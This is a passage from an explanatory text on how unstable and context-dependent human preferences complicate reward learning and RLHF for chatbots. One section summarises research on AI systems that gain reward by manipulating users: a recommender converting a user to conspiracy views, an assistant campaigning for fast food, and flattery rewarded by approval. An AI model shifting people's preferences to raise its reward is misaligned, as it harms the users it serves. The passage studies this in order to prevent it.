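Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries. Of the 16 questions on which the original subjects had shown a clear preference, 15 gave a significant result in the same direction. They also compared pairs of questions that people should answer consistently under expected utility theory, and 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated. However, 77% of the effects on single questions were smaller than in 1979. The reflection effect, in which people avoid risks with gains and seek them with losses, replicated in 73% of tests across countries, while the other five effects replicated in every country.

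Prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of answers, but random clicking would agree with it about 75% of the time. Two questions with two options each have four possible patterns of answers. Expected utility theory typically allows two of these, and prospect theory allows the same two plus one more. Better evidence for prospect theory is that 47% of the pairs fit it but not expected utility theory, compared with about 25% for random clicking. Many people still didn't follow the typical pattern, so a developer who built loss aversion into a model of every user would be wrong about some of them.

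The disease problem, which comes from the later paper, was not among these questions. The Many Labs project repeated the problem in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half the original size.

Some researchers object that the two wordings don't state the same facts. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200 will live. If she also reads "400 people will die" as at least 400, the programme in the first wording is better than the one in the second, and she can consistently prefer the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other. In 2014, David Mandel reported that many people do read the numbers this way, and that the effect disappeared when he added the word "exactly". But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin found in 2016 that framing effects survived when they removed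 the ambiguity.

The objection also doesn't easily explain the answers to a question about money from the 1979 paper. Some subjects imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more. Others imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 and tossing a coin for 1,000 or 2,000. In the first version 84% took the certain amount, and in the second 69% gambled. Ruggeri and colleagues replicated this contrast, among others, in all 19 countries. Subjects are unlikely to have read a fixed sum of money as "at least" that sum, so ambiguity may explain part of the disease result, but it can't explain framing effects in general.

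To test for framing effects in a set of chatbot comparisons, a developer could write two equivalent versions of the instructions and randomly assign annotators to them. Similar requests in PluriHarms hinted at such effects, but nobody had varied the wording on purpose. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to treat a person's choosing A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference for A, but they object when her choices depend on something the trained system shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers on the screen.

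### Choosing and pricing

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared two ways of asking about the same gambles. Here is a pair of the kind they used:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16.00 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

When offered a safe bet and a long shot, many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic called this a preference reversal. They found it again in 1973 among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, and in 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott still found it in experiments they had designed to discredit it.

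Suppose Ana chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $4 and the long shot for $6. If she values each bet exactly as much as its price, her preferences form a cycle, because she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and values $4 the same as the safe bet. Alternatively, her prices may not measure the same thing as her choices. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested these explanations by also having people choose between bets and fixed amounts of cash. They attributed only about a tenth of reversals to cycles, and about two-thirds to people pricing the long shot too high.

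One likely reason is that naming a price draws attention to the prizes, since both are amounts of money, while choosing between the bets gives more weight to the chance of winning. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking in mind before they are asked. They build a preference when they answer, from whatever considerations seem relevant, and the form of the answer affects which ones do. On this view, Ana may not have had a true preference between the bets, so neither her price nor her choice should be treated as a distorted report of one.

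Random errors can't easily explain this. If Ana were simply careless, she would also sometimes choose the long shot and set a higher price on the safe bet, but reversals in that direction are much less common.

### Rating and comparing chatbot answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for the same kind of disagreement in judgments of language models' answers. Some annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, while others saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments under each method and converted the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4.

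| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods agreed on only 40.6% of the 500 pairs. They would have agreed on 33% by chance, given how often each method gave each verdict. But in most of the disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other favored an answer. The methods favored opposite answers in 14.2% of pairs.

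Bansal and colleagues conclude that people's preferences depend on whether they give ratings or make comparisons. Their human data are weak evidence for this, because 13 people gave the ratings and a different 13 made the comparisons. The researchers also checked how often one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others who made comparisons, and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so much of the disagreement could have come from ordinary differences between people. The method may still have had some effect, because combined judgments should be more reliable than one person's and so should agree more often.

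Their AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, avoids this problem because the same model gave both the ratings and the comparisons. The two agreed on 42% of about 42,000 pairs of answers and favored opposite answers in 8.9%. Much of the disagreement came from ties, because the model gave both answers the same rating in 57.4% of pairs.

The annotators' explanations suggest a possible cause of a true reversal. In one example, people comparing two answers preferred the one packed with detail and found the other dull, but people rating the answers separately marked the detailed one down for being dense and not following the instructions. Annotators may compare an answer with the request when they see it alone, but they will notice how two answers differ when they see them together.

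The choice between ratings and comparisons also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 answers to each new request. People judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers in pairs, the answers selected by the comparison-trained model had a win rate 11.2 percentage points higher than unselected answers, while those selected by the ratings-trained model had a win rate 5.3 points higher. When people rated answers separately, the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared, with gains of 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the ratings-trained one.

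Later research doesn't show that either method is better overall. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used four language models as judges, recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. In another test, the judges were supposed to assess only whether the answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. The judges gave the answers identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but called them equal in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

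This makes separate scores look safer, because a judge who has to choose between equally good answers will choose by style. But a scale from 1 to 7 can hide differences that matter. These judges were also models, and people may react differently.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that human experts judging aesthetic quality agreed more when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons, and at 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently, with one giving the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and another 81%. The share of comparisons they called ties ranged from none to about a quarter. These results don't conflict with those of Tripathi and colleagues, since people could agree more when comparing partly because the same superficial features attract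 them all.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports widespread inconsistency between scores and comparisons in every model it tested, especially on harder questions. Human annotators also had trouble making consistent comparisons when the answers were complex and of high quality. Developers therefore can't get consistent judgments just by replacing people with models. Answers also depend on the options offered. Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey dramatically changes the distribution of answers.

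### Adding another option

Luce's choice rule keeps the odds between two options the same whatever else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the standard counterexample, half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. All three options have equal utility, so Luce's rule predicts that each will get a third of the commuters. But the new bus gives drivers no reason to stop driving, so half the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each bus.

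| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| After, by Luce's rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After, in reality | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

To test for this, we can offer people different sets of options and see whether the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same. Here the odds of the car against the red bus change from 1:1 to 2:1. In 1984, Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden turned this idea into a statistical test. We fit the model to all the options, drop one option, refit the model, and check whether the estimates have changed by more than chance would explain.

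Choices can fail this test even when nobody's preferences depend on the menu. In the example, half of the commuters always prefer the car, and the rest always prefer a bus and don't care about its colour. The rule fails because it assumes that the appeal of each option varies randomly and independently, even for two buses that differ only in colour.

The decoy effect is harder to reconcile with stable preferences. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a $100 hotel rated 7 and a $150 hotel rated 9. We then add a $160 hotel rated 8.5. It is worse than the $150 hotel on both price and rating, so hardly anyone should want it, but it has a higher rating than the $100 hotel. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto studied choices among products such as cars, restaurants and beers, and found that adding such a decoy increased the share of people who chose the option that dominated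 it.

No random utility model can explain why a decoy makes another option more popular if people's utilities stay the same when the menu changes. In these models, an added option can take choices from the others, but it can't make any of them more likely to be chosen. A decoy effect therefore refutes all of these models, while the blue bus example refutes only Luce's rule.

Researchers disagree about how much decoys matter outside the laboratory. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the decoy effect usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a numerical quality rating. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported the same year that most of their attempts to produce the effect had failed. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on conditions these studies often didn't meet, such as people noticing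 that one option dominates another. A 2020 study of an online diamond shop by Chunhua Wu and Koray Cosguner partly supports both sides. They estimated that shoppers usually failed to notice when one diamond dominated another, but that decoys still raised the shop's gross profit by about 14%. This estimate relies on a statistical model of what shoppers noticed, since nobody assigned the decoys at random.

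The negative results may be a better guide to how annotators would react to a decoy, because chatbot answers don't come with a table of prices and grades, as diamonds and the products in the original experiments do.

### Near-duplicate answers and context terms

The problem of the two buses is more likely to arise with reward models, because a language model often writes several versions of the same answer. Suppose half of users want a short recipe and the other half want a detailed one. When users choose between a short recipe, A, and a detailed one, B, each wins 50% of the time. A developer then adds B′, which is almost identical to B, and asks each user to click the best of the three. A gets 50% of the clicks, and B and B′ get 25% each.

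If she fits Luce's rule with β = 1, she infers that A's utility is ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than B's. If the original model was equally likely to write A or B, ideal training with optimisation strength λ = 10 would make it write A 1,024 times as often as B, even though users are evenly divided between them.

The error changes direction if she asks for full rankings and fits the Plackett–Luce model. Half of users rank A first and half rank it last, and the best-fitting utility for A is 0.25 lower than B's. If she splits the rankings into pairs and fits Bradley–Terry, all three recipes get the same utility, as they should. Comparing two answers at a time therefore avoids this bias, but developers who record which of several drafts a user picks, or who fit rankings directly, have to account for it.

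One remedy is to tell the model which options are similar. A nested logit model first groups them and gives the whole group the utility

μ ln Σ exp(u(j)/μ)

where u(j) is the utility of option j, the sum runs over the group, and μ, between 0 and 1, measures how different its members are. If all the recipes have a utility of 0, the detailed pair is worth μ ln 2 and A's predicted share is 1/(1 + 2^μ). With μ at 1, this is Luce's 33%. As μ approaches 0, it rises to the correct 50%. For chatbot answers, someone has to decide which ones belong together, which is easy for two copies of a recipe and much harder for two essays that share half of their arguments.

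Grouping can't produce a decoy effect, because a nested logit model with μ in this range is still a random utility model with fixed utilities. Context-dependent models let an option's utility change with the menu:

u(A | menu) = u(A) + Σ c(A, j)

The sum runs over the other options j, and c(A, j) is how much the presence of j raises or lowers A's utility. Suppose the two hotels have equal utility and the decoy's utility is 3 lower. Without context terms, adding the decoy reduces the $150 hotel's share from 50% to about 49%. If the decoy adds 0.5 to that hotel's utility, its share rises to 61%.

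The extra flexibility requires much more data. A model of ten options needs 90 context terms in addition to the ten utilities. The developer must also show the same options in different menus, because comparisons of fixed pairs can't separate utilities from context terms. Option A beats option B if the sum of its utility and context term is higher than B's, so context terms could explain any set of results, including a cycle. Christiano and colleagues' video clips and most chatbot data come in pairs, which avoids the near-duplicate problem but prevents developers from using them to measure context effects.

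### Changing how people judge

Since the question affects the answer, developers could choose a question that makes people answer as their model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery-van game from Knox and colleagues' earlier work. They wanted people to judge short stretches of driving either by partial return, the reward collected so far, or by regret, how far the driving fell short of the best available. All subjects first learned the game's payoffs.

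In the first experiment, some subjects saw each path's partial return on the screen, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers. In the second, subjects learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised judging paths by it, with feedback. In a variant, they trained on the van task and were then tested on a space game with different payoffs. The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judging by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judging by regret.

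The table gives the percentage of judgments that matched the intended rule, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence:

| Change | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

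Both kinds of displayed number had large effects, but showing them requires knowing the true reward, which is what developers are trying to find out. Training is more practical, and it failed to transfer only for regret, which is harder to calculate. Subjects in that group also found it harder to concentrate. Rewording had a significant effect only for partial return. The control groups already agreed with regret more often than with partial return, so there was less room to push them towards regret.

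In a final experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would judge by how much better or worse the van's prospects had become. This wording had no significant effect on agreement with that rule, but judgments moved significantly towards regret. Developers therefore can't assume that a new wording will have the intended effect.

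The figures for training and rewording come from only nine or ten people per group. Each person made about 50 judgments, but the significance tests treat every judgment as independent, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. The researchers removed many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the people left in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

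The trained groups also answered a different question. People trained in partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far", which is a calculation rather than a preference. When later asked how often they agreed with the rule, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while people trained in regret averaged 6.3. The partial return group seems to have applied a rule they only partly accepted.

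Answers that agreed more closely with the assumed rule usually led to a better reward function. In most of the experiments, rewards learned from the influenced answers produced near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers. Participants trained in partial return were an exception. Their answers fit the model much better than the control group's but led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problem that Knox and colleagues had earlier found with partial return.

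Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward. This is plausible in the game, because the subjects had learned a fixed set of payoffs. Annotators judging a chatbot don't start with such a set, so if their answers change when a developer rewords the question, she can't tell whether they are expressing the same preferences differently or have formed new ones.

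## Handling preferences that change over time

Preferences can also change while the wording and the options stay the same. People change their minds as an option gets closer in time, judge differently when they are hungry or upset, and develop different tastes over the years. A system that is learning someone's preferences may also change them. A model that gives each option one fixed utility treats all of these changes as random error, but they won't cancel out if most people change in the same direction.

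### Changing one's mind as an option gets closer

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a constant discount factor γ, so that each further day of waiting shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Real people often discount most steeply over short delays, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. In 1987 James Mazur proposed a formula for it, in which we divide the amount of a reward by a number that rises steadily with the delay. With a discount rate of 0.1 per day, the value is

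V = amount / (1 + 0.1 × days)

Suppose Ana values a payment due in d days at its dollar amount divided by 1 + d/10. If she can have $50 now or $100 in 20 days, she takes the $50, because the $100 is worth only 100/3, or about 33, to her. If both payments are 60 days further away, the $50 is worth 50/7, or about 7.1, and the $100 is worth 100/9, or about 11.1, so she plans to wait for the $100. Ten days before the $50 is due, both are worth 25, and after that she prefers the $50.

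With a constant γ she would never reverse her choice, because the extra 20 days would always reduce the value of the larger sum by the same proportion. An observer who assumed a constant γ would infer from her first choice that γ was below 0.966 per day, and from her second that it was above 0.966.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, looked for reversals of this kind in people's food choices. They offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered in a week, and asked which one they would want. The options were fruit and unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars and crisps. A week later they returned and asked again, without mentioning the earlier choice. Each visit was either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry, which gave four groups of 50. The last two columns give the percentage who switched to each kind of snack, among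 those who had planned to have the other kind.

| Hungry when planning | Hungry on the day | Planned an unhealthy snack | Switched to unhealthy | Switched to healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 78% | 82% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 56% | 82% | 7% |
| Yes | No | 44% | 69% | 0% |
| No | No | 26% | 62% | 8% |

Overall, about half of the employees planned to have an unhealthy snack, but about 83% took one on the day. A Bradley–Terry model with β at 1 gives the two kinds of snack about equal utility when fitted to the plans, but gives unhealthy snacks a utility about 1.6 higher when fitted to the choices on the day. Random error would have produced roughly as many switches in each direction, but about 70 people switched to an unhealthy snack and only about five switched to fruit. The researchers reminded people that they could have any snack they wanted, which may have encouraged switching but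 doesn't explain why nearly all of it was towards unhealthy snacks.

Both snacks arrive at the same time but their effects come at different times, so the formula for money needs some adapting. In Read and van Leeuwen's example, one option is worth 25 immediately and 200 later, while the other is worth 100 immediately and 100 later. Suppose a person halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. If she chooses on the spot, the first option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the second 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the second. If she chooses in advance, she halves everything, so the first is worth 112.5 and the second 100, and she takes the first.

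The people in the top row of the table were as hungry when they planned as they would be on the day, so they should have known how they would feel. Yet most of those who had planned to eat fruit switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The researchers also found a larger shift among women than among men, so a developer shouldn't assume everyone favours the present to the same degree.

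A food delivery company could account for some of this by recording how far ahead each customer ordered and including that delay in its model. Otherwise, the inferred utilities would depend on the mix of early and late orders in the data.

### Changes in the annotator's state

Hunger at the time of planning also affected the choices. Among employees who would be hungry on the day, 78% planned an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when asked, compared with 56% if they had just eaten. The snack was a week away, so their hunger when asked should have made no difference. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to people's difficulty imagining a state other than their current one. They used the time of day as a proxy for hunger, so tiredness may have contributed too.

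Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators' states could affect how they judge chatbot answers. Those who work for long periods with distressing material, such as conversations about abuse or suicide, might come to favour answers that comfort the user immediately, validate whatever the user feels and put off giving advice.

Suppose a fraction f of judgments come from annotators in such a state, and the state raises the chance that they choose the comforting answer by δ. That answer's share of wins then rises by fδ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an answer that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%, and its fitted utility rises by 0.12. If the original model was equally likely to write either answer, ideal training with an optimisation strength λ of 10 would make the comforting one exp(10 × 0.12), or about 3.3, times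 as likely as the other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use λ for the weight of the penalty instead, so an optimisation strength of 10 is a λ of 0.1 in their formula. With a penalty weight of 10, the comforting answer would be only about 1% more likely than the other.

Hiring more annotators wouldn't remove the shift if they worked under the same conditions. The shift could also be hard to notice, because the answers of people who share an employer and a schedule may shift together. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments within a group. Their answers are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. The standard error of a 50% share rises from 1.6 points to 7.2, so a shift of 3 points would look like chance.

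Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk published their proposal at the end of September 2026 and have not tested it. They chose the values of f, δ and the correlation for illustration, and they acknowledge having no direct evidence of such a shift in preference data. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, whose working conditions may differ from those of people who compare chatbot answers.

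A planned pilot study will use three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, from successive stages of its training. It will test whether comforting language can be measured reliably and whether the amount differs between versions. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that distressed annotators caused it, since developers may have made a model warmer on purpose. A more direct test would check whether annotators favour validating answers more as their exposure to distressing material increases, but only companies have the records needed.

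A company could also run an experiment by randomly assigning annotators to distressing or neutral material and then giving everyone the same comparisons. A few hundred comparisons in each group should reveal a shift as large as 15 points. The experiment would need ethical review because it could harm the annotators. But the usual check, testing a reward model on comparisons it wasn't trained on, can't detect the shift if those comparisons come from the same annotators in the same state.

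### Change over years

Anyone designing a recommender that has ten years of a person's choices must decide how many of those choices still matter. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people how much they had changed in the past ten years or expected to change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both covered the same decade of life. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered.

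This was true of personality, values and preferences. In one study, 7,130 people named their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and their best friend, and said whether each had been different ten years earlier or would be different ten years later. In a second study, with 170 people, one group would pay an average of $129 today for a ticket to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. The other group would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week.

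Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the research relied on people's memories of themselves rather than measurements of how they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly addressed this using a separate survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the survey result was 0.52, compared with 0.51 based on people's memories and 0.65 based on their predictions.

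This suggests that the memories were accurate and the predictions were wrong, but the 0.52 reflects errors in the personality test as well as change. If people's scores would agree at only 0.8 when they retook the test after a week, then 0.52 after ten years would correspond to about 0.65 in the personalities themselves, which is what people predicted. The survey also didn't measure preferences.

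The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which Berreby described on the website Big Think. Someone can expect to change without knowing how. Suppose each of Ana's five favourites has a 30% chance of changing over the next decade. Her best guess is that each one will stay the same, so she predicts no changes. Yet there is an 83% chance that at least one will change, and ten years later she will report 1.5 changes on average. Her predictions and memories would show the "illusion" even though she made no mistake.

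Quoidbach and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of 1,163 people by asking how much they would "change as a person", and still found that people expected less change than they remembered. In the study of favourites, people answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers then reduced to "same" or "different". With the full scale, the effect was still statistically significant but only about a third as large. We would expect this if Ellenberg's objection explained much of the result for preferences.

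Some predictions of little change may also be correct. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected neither trait to change further. These beliefs roughly match how the traits usually develop with age. Still, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026) describes robust evidence that personality continues to develop throughout life. There is therefore stronger evidence that people change than that they fail to expect it.

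In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as fixed, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and experience. On their account, someone who listens to more and more classical music has always wanted to enjoy music, and practice has made her better at enjoying this kind. This approach stops economists from explaining every surprising choice as a change in tastes. But a recommender still has to track change, because the way she ranks a symphony against a pop song has changed, whether we attribute this to her tastes or to her experience.

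Research on attitudes to risk gives some direct evidence of stability. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, and 109 of the adults returned after six months. The measures included questions about willingness to take risks, questions about habits such as smoking, and tasks such as choosing between gambles. The researchers extracted a general factor that mostly reflected what people said about themselves. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* reports that this factor's correlation with itself after six months was 0.85, higher than for any of the behavioural tasks.

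Results on the risk-preference tasks correlated only weakly with people's descriptions of themselves (0.06 on average) and with each other (0.08). If a developer measured risk preference with one task and then used a different one six months later, she would probably conclude that most people's preferences had changed, even if none had.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures and separated random error from lasting change. They estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, which is roughly the correlation we would see between two measurements taken so close together that nobody had changed:

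| Kind of measure | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Statements about one's willingness to take risks | 0.61 |
| Reports of how often one takes them | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 |

Correlations also fell as the interval between measurements grew, so some of the change was real. The reliability of reported habits ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking.

These correlations show whether people keep their positions relative to one another. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect, although a system that recommends investments would need to update its advice to everyone. Frey and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with substantial change over a lifetime. Six months is also a short time, and attitudes to risk may be more stable than tastes in music.

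A simple way to allow for lasting change is to give recent choices more weight. Suppose someone watches thrillers on 73% of evenings for five years, then on only 27% in the sixth. With β at 1, pooling all six years gives thrillers a utility 0.63 higher than the alternative, although in the latest year the alternative's utility is higher by 1. If each year counts half as much as the one after it, the estimated difference is about zero. Using only the latest year gives the right answer, but estimates become noisier as we discard more data. Using only the latest year would also be a mistake if she had watched fewer thrillers only because her new partner disliked them.

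### When the system changes the person

Preferences can change independently of the system that learns them, but the system may also change them. For example, a video site affects what people watch, which may affect what they come to like. If the site learns to maximise clicks over a long period, it may learn to change people's tastes because that earns more clicks than serving the tastes they already have.

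*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover preferences that change. A standard Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. The paper's extension, called a dynamic reward MDP, has a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is everything about the person that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the state of the world.

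In their main example, a system can show Bob a conspiracy video or do nothing at each step. Bob dislikes such videos at first and scores one at −100. Watching one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next at +100, but he returns to his original views if the system stops. Doing nothing scores 0. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, it does nothing when there is only one step. With two steps, showing him videos breaks even, and with three it earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system therefore converts him whenever it has more than two steps.

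A sum of scores given at the time is only one possible objective. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily for three months, and it can do one of three things. If it serves salads, she scores them 2 every month. If it soothes her worries about health and serves mixed meals, she gives 0 in the first month, then relaxes and gives 5 in each of the others. If it campaigns for fast food, she hates this for two months and gives −10 each time, but by the third month she is a convert and gives 10. The totals depend on which of her preferences we use to judge all three months:

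| Assistant's policy | Judged by her preferences at the start | Judged by her preferences at the time | Judged by her preferences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve salads | **6** | 6 | 6 |
| Soothe her worries | 0 | **10** | 15 |
| Campaign for fast food | −30 | −10 | **30** |

Each objective selects a different policy. Judging the assistant by Alice's preferences at the time rewards it for making her easier to please, as long as she doesn't object too much along the way. Judging it by her preferences at the end rewards even the campaign, because her earlier objections no longer count. The assistant already knows what Alice wants in every month, so better inference wouldn't solve the problem.

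Judging by her initial preferences avoids manipulation here, but it can cause problems in other cases. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, then by this standard it should keep showing him conspiracy videos, which prevents him from changing back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their other example is a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

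Relying on initial preferences can even reward a system for changing someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man doesn't pursue his greatest ambition, which is to be a poet. His initial preferences favour an assistant motivating him to pursue it, but once he lives as a poet, he finds that he is averse to it.

Carroll and colleagues argue that these objectives resemble those of existing systems. When a recommender uses reinforcement learning on clicks, each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. When developers fit a reward model to someone's judgments and then train a system on it, they arguably use the person's initial preferences. Training a chatbot on its users' latest approval can reward flattery.

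Making the system plan less far ahead is a partial remedy. With a horizon of one step, the system has no incentive to convert Bob because it ignores later rewards. But Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter horizon can introduce other incentives to influence people. They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

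Good and bad influence can look the same mathematically. Suppose a tutoring app persuades Bob to practise the piano, which he hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy example, yet many people would welcome this change. Choosing an objective therefore requires deciding which version of Bob's preferences it should follow.

Carroll and other colleagues had earlier proposed a way to limit a recommender's influence on users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A developer first trains a model of how preferences change and uses it to predict how a new recommender would shift them, before releasing the recommender. She then defines which shifts are safe, for example by comparing the predicted preferences with users' initial ones or with those they would develop if recommendations were random.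 Finally, she penalises the recommender for causing shifts beyond those she defined as safe.

In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty kept users' preferences significantly closer to the safe ones. The researchers had not yet applied the method to data from real users. Nobody can observe those users' preferences directly, but a developer could check whether the model predicts their clicks. The developer would still have to choose which preference shifts count as safe. Penalising every departure from users' initial preferences would give the recommender less reason to introduce a pop fan to jazz, even if he would have been glad to discover it.

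## Combining the answers of people who disagree

Most preference datasets contain answers from many people, and developers usually fit a single utility to all of them. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Sixty would each gain 1 unit of utility from getting A instead of B, and the other 40 would each gain 5 from getting B instead of A. If they all pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and with β at 1 its fitted utility is 0.41 higher than B's. But if everyone got A instead of B, the first group would gain 60 units in total and the second would lose 200, so people would be better off with B by an average of 1.4 units each.

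Training can magnify the mistake. If the original model is equally likely to write either answer, ideal training with an optimisation strength λ of 10 makes A about 58 times as likely as B.

The comparisons are misleading because a choice records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. When people choose unreliably, how often they pick an answer gives some of the missing information. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β at 1, the 60 people who prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40 who prefer B pick it more than 99% of the time. A then wins only 44% of comparisons, and the fit correctly ranks B higher. Once β is above about 1.6, the 60 pick A so reliably that it wins most comparisons, and the fit ranks A higher again.

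We can call B better on average only if a unit of utility represents the same amount for everyone. Choices alone can't establish this, because we could multiply all of one person's utilities by five and she would still make the same choices between gambles. If we instead rescale everyone's utilities so that the answer they prefer scores 1 and the other scores 0, A has the higher average, 0.6 to B's 0.4.

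Using the same β for everyone assumes that everyone follows their preferences equally reliably. Someone who picks B every time then appears to care more than someone who wavers, although she may just read more carefully. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) assume instead that everyone shares one reward and differs only in how reliably they follow it. Their model predicts this reliability from information about the person, such as age. That makes sense if some annotators know more about the subject than others. But if the 60 and the 40 simply have different tastes, the model can explain their disagreement only by treating one group as bad judges.

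### Borda counts

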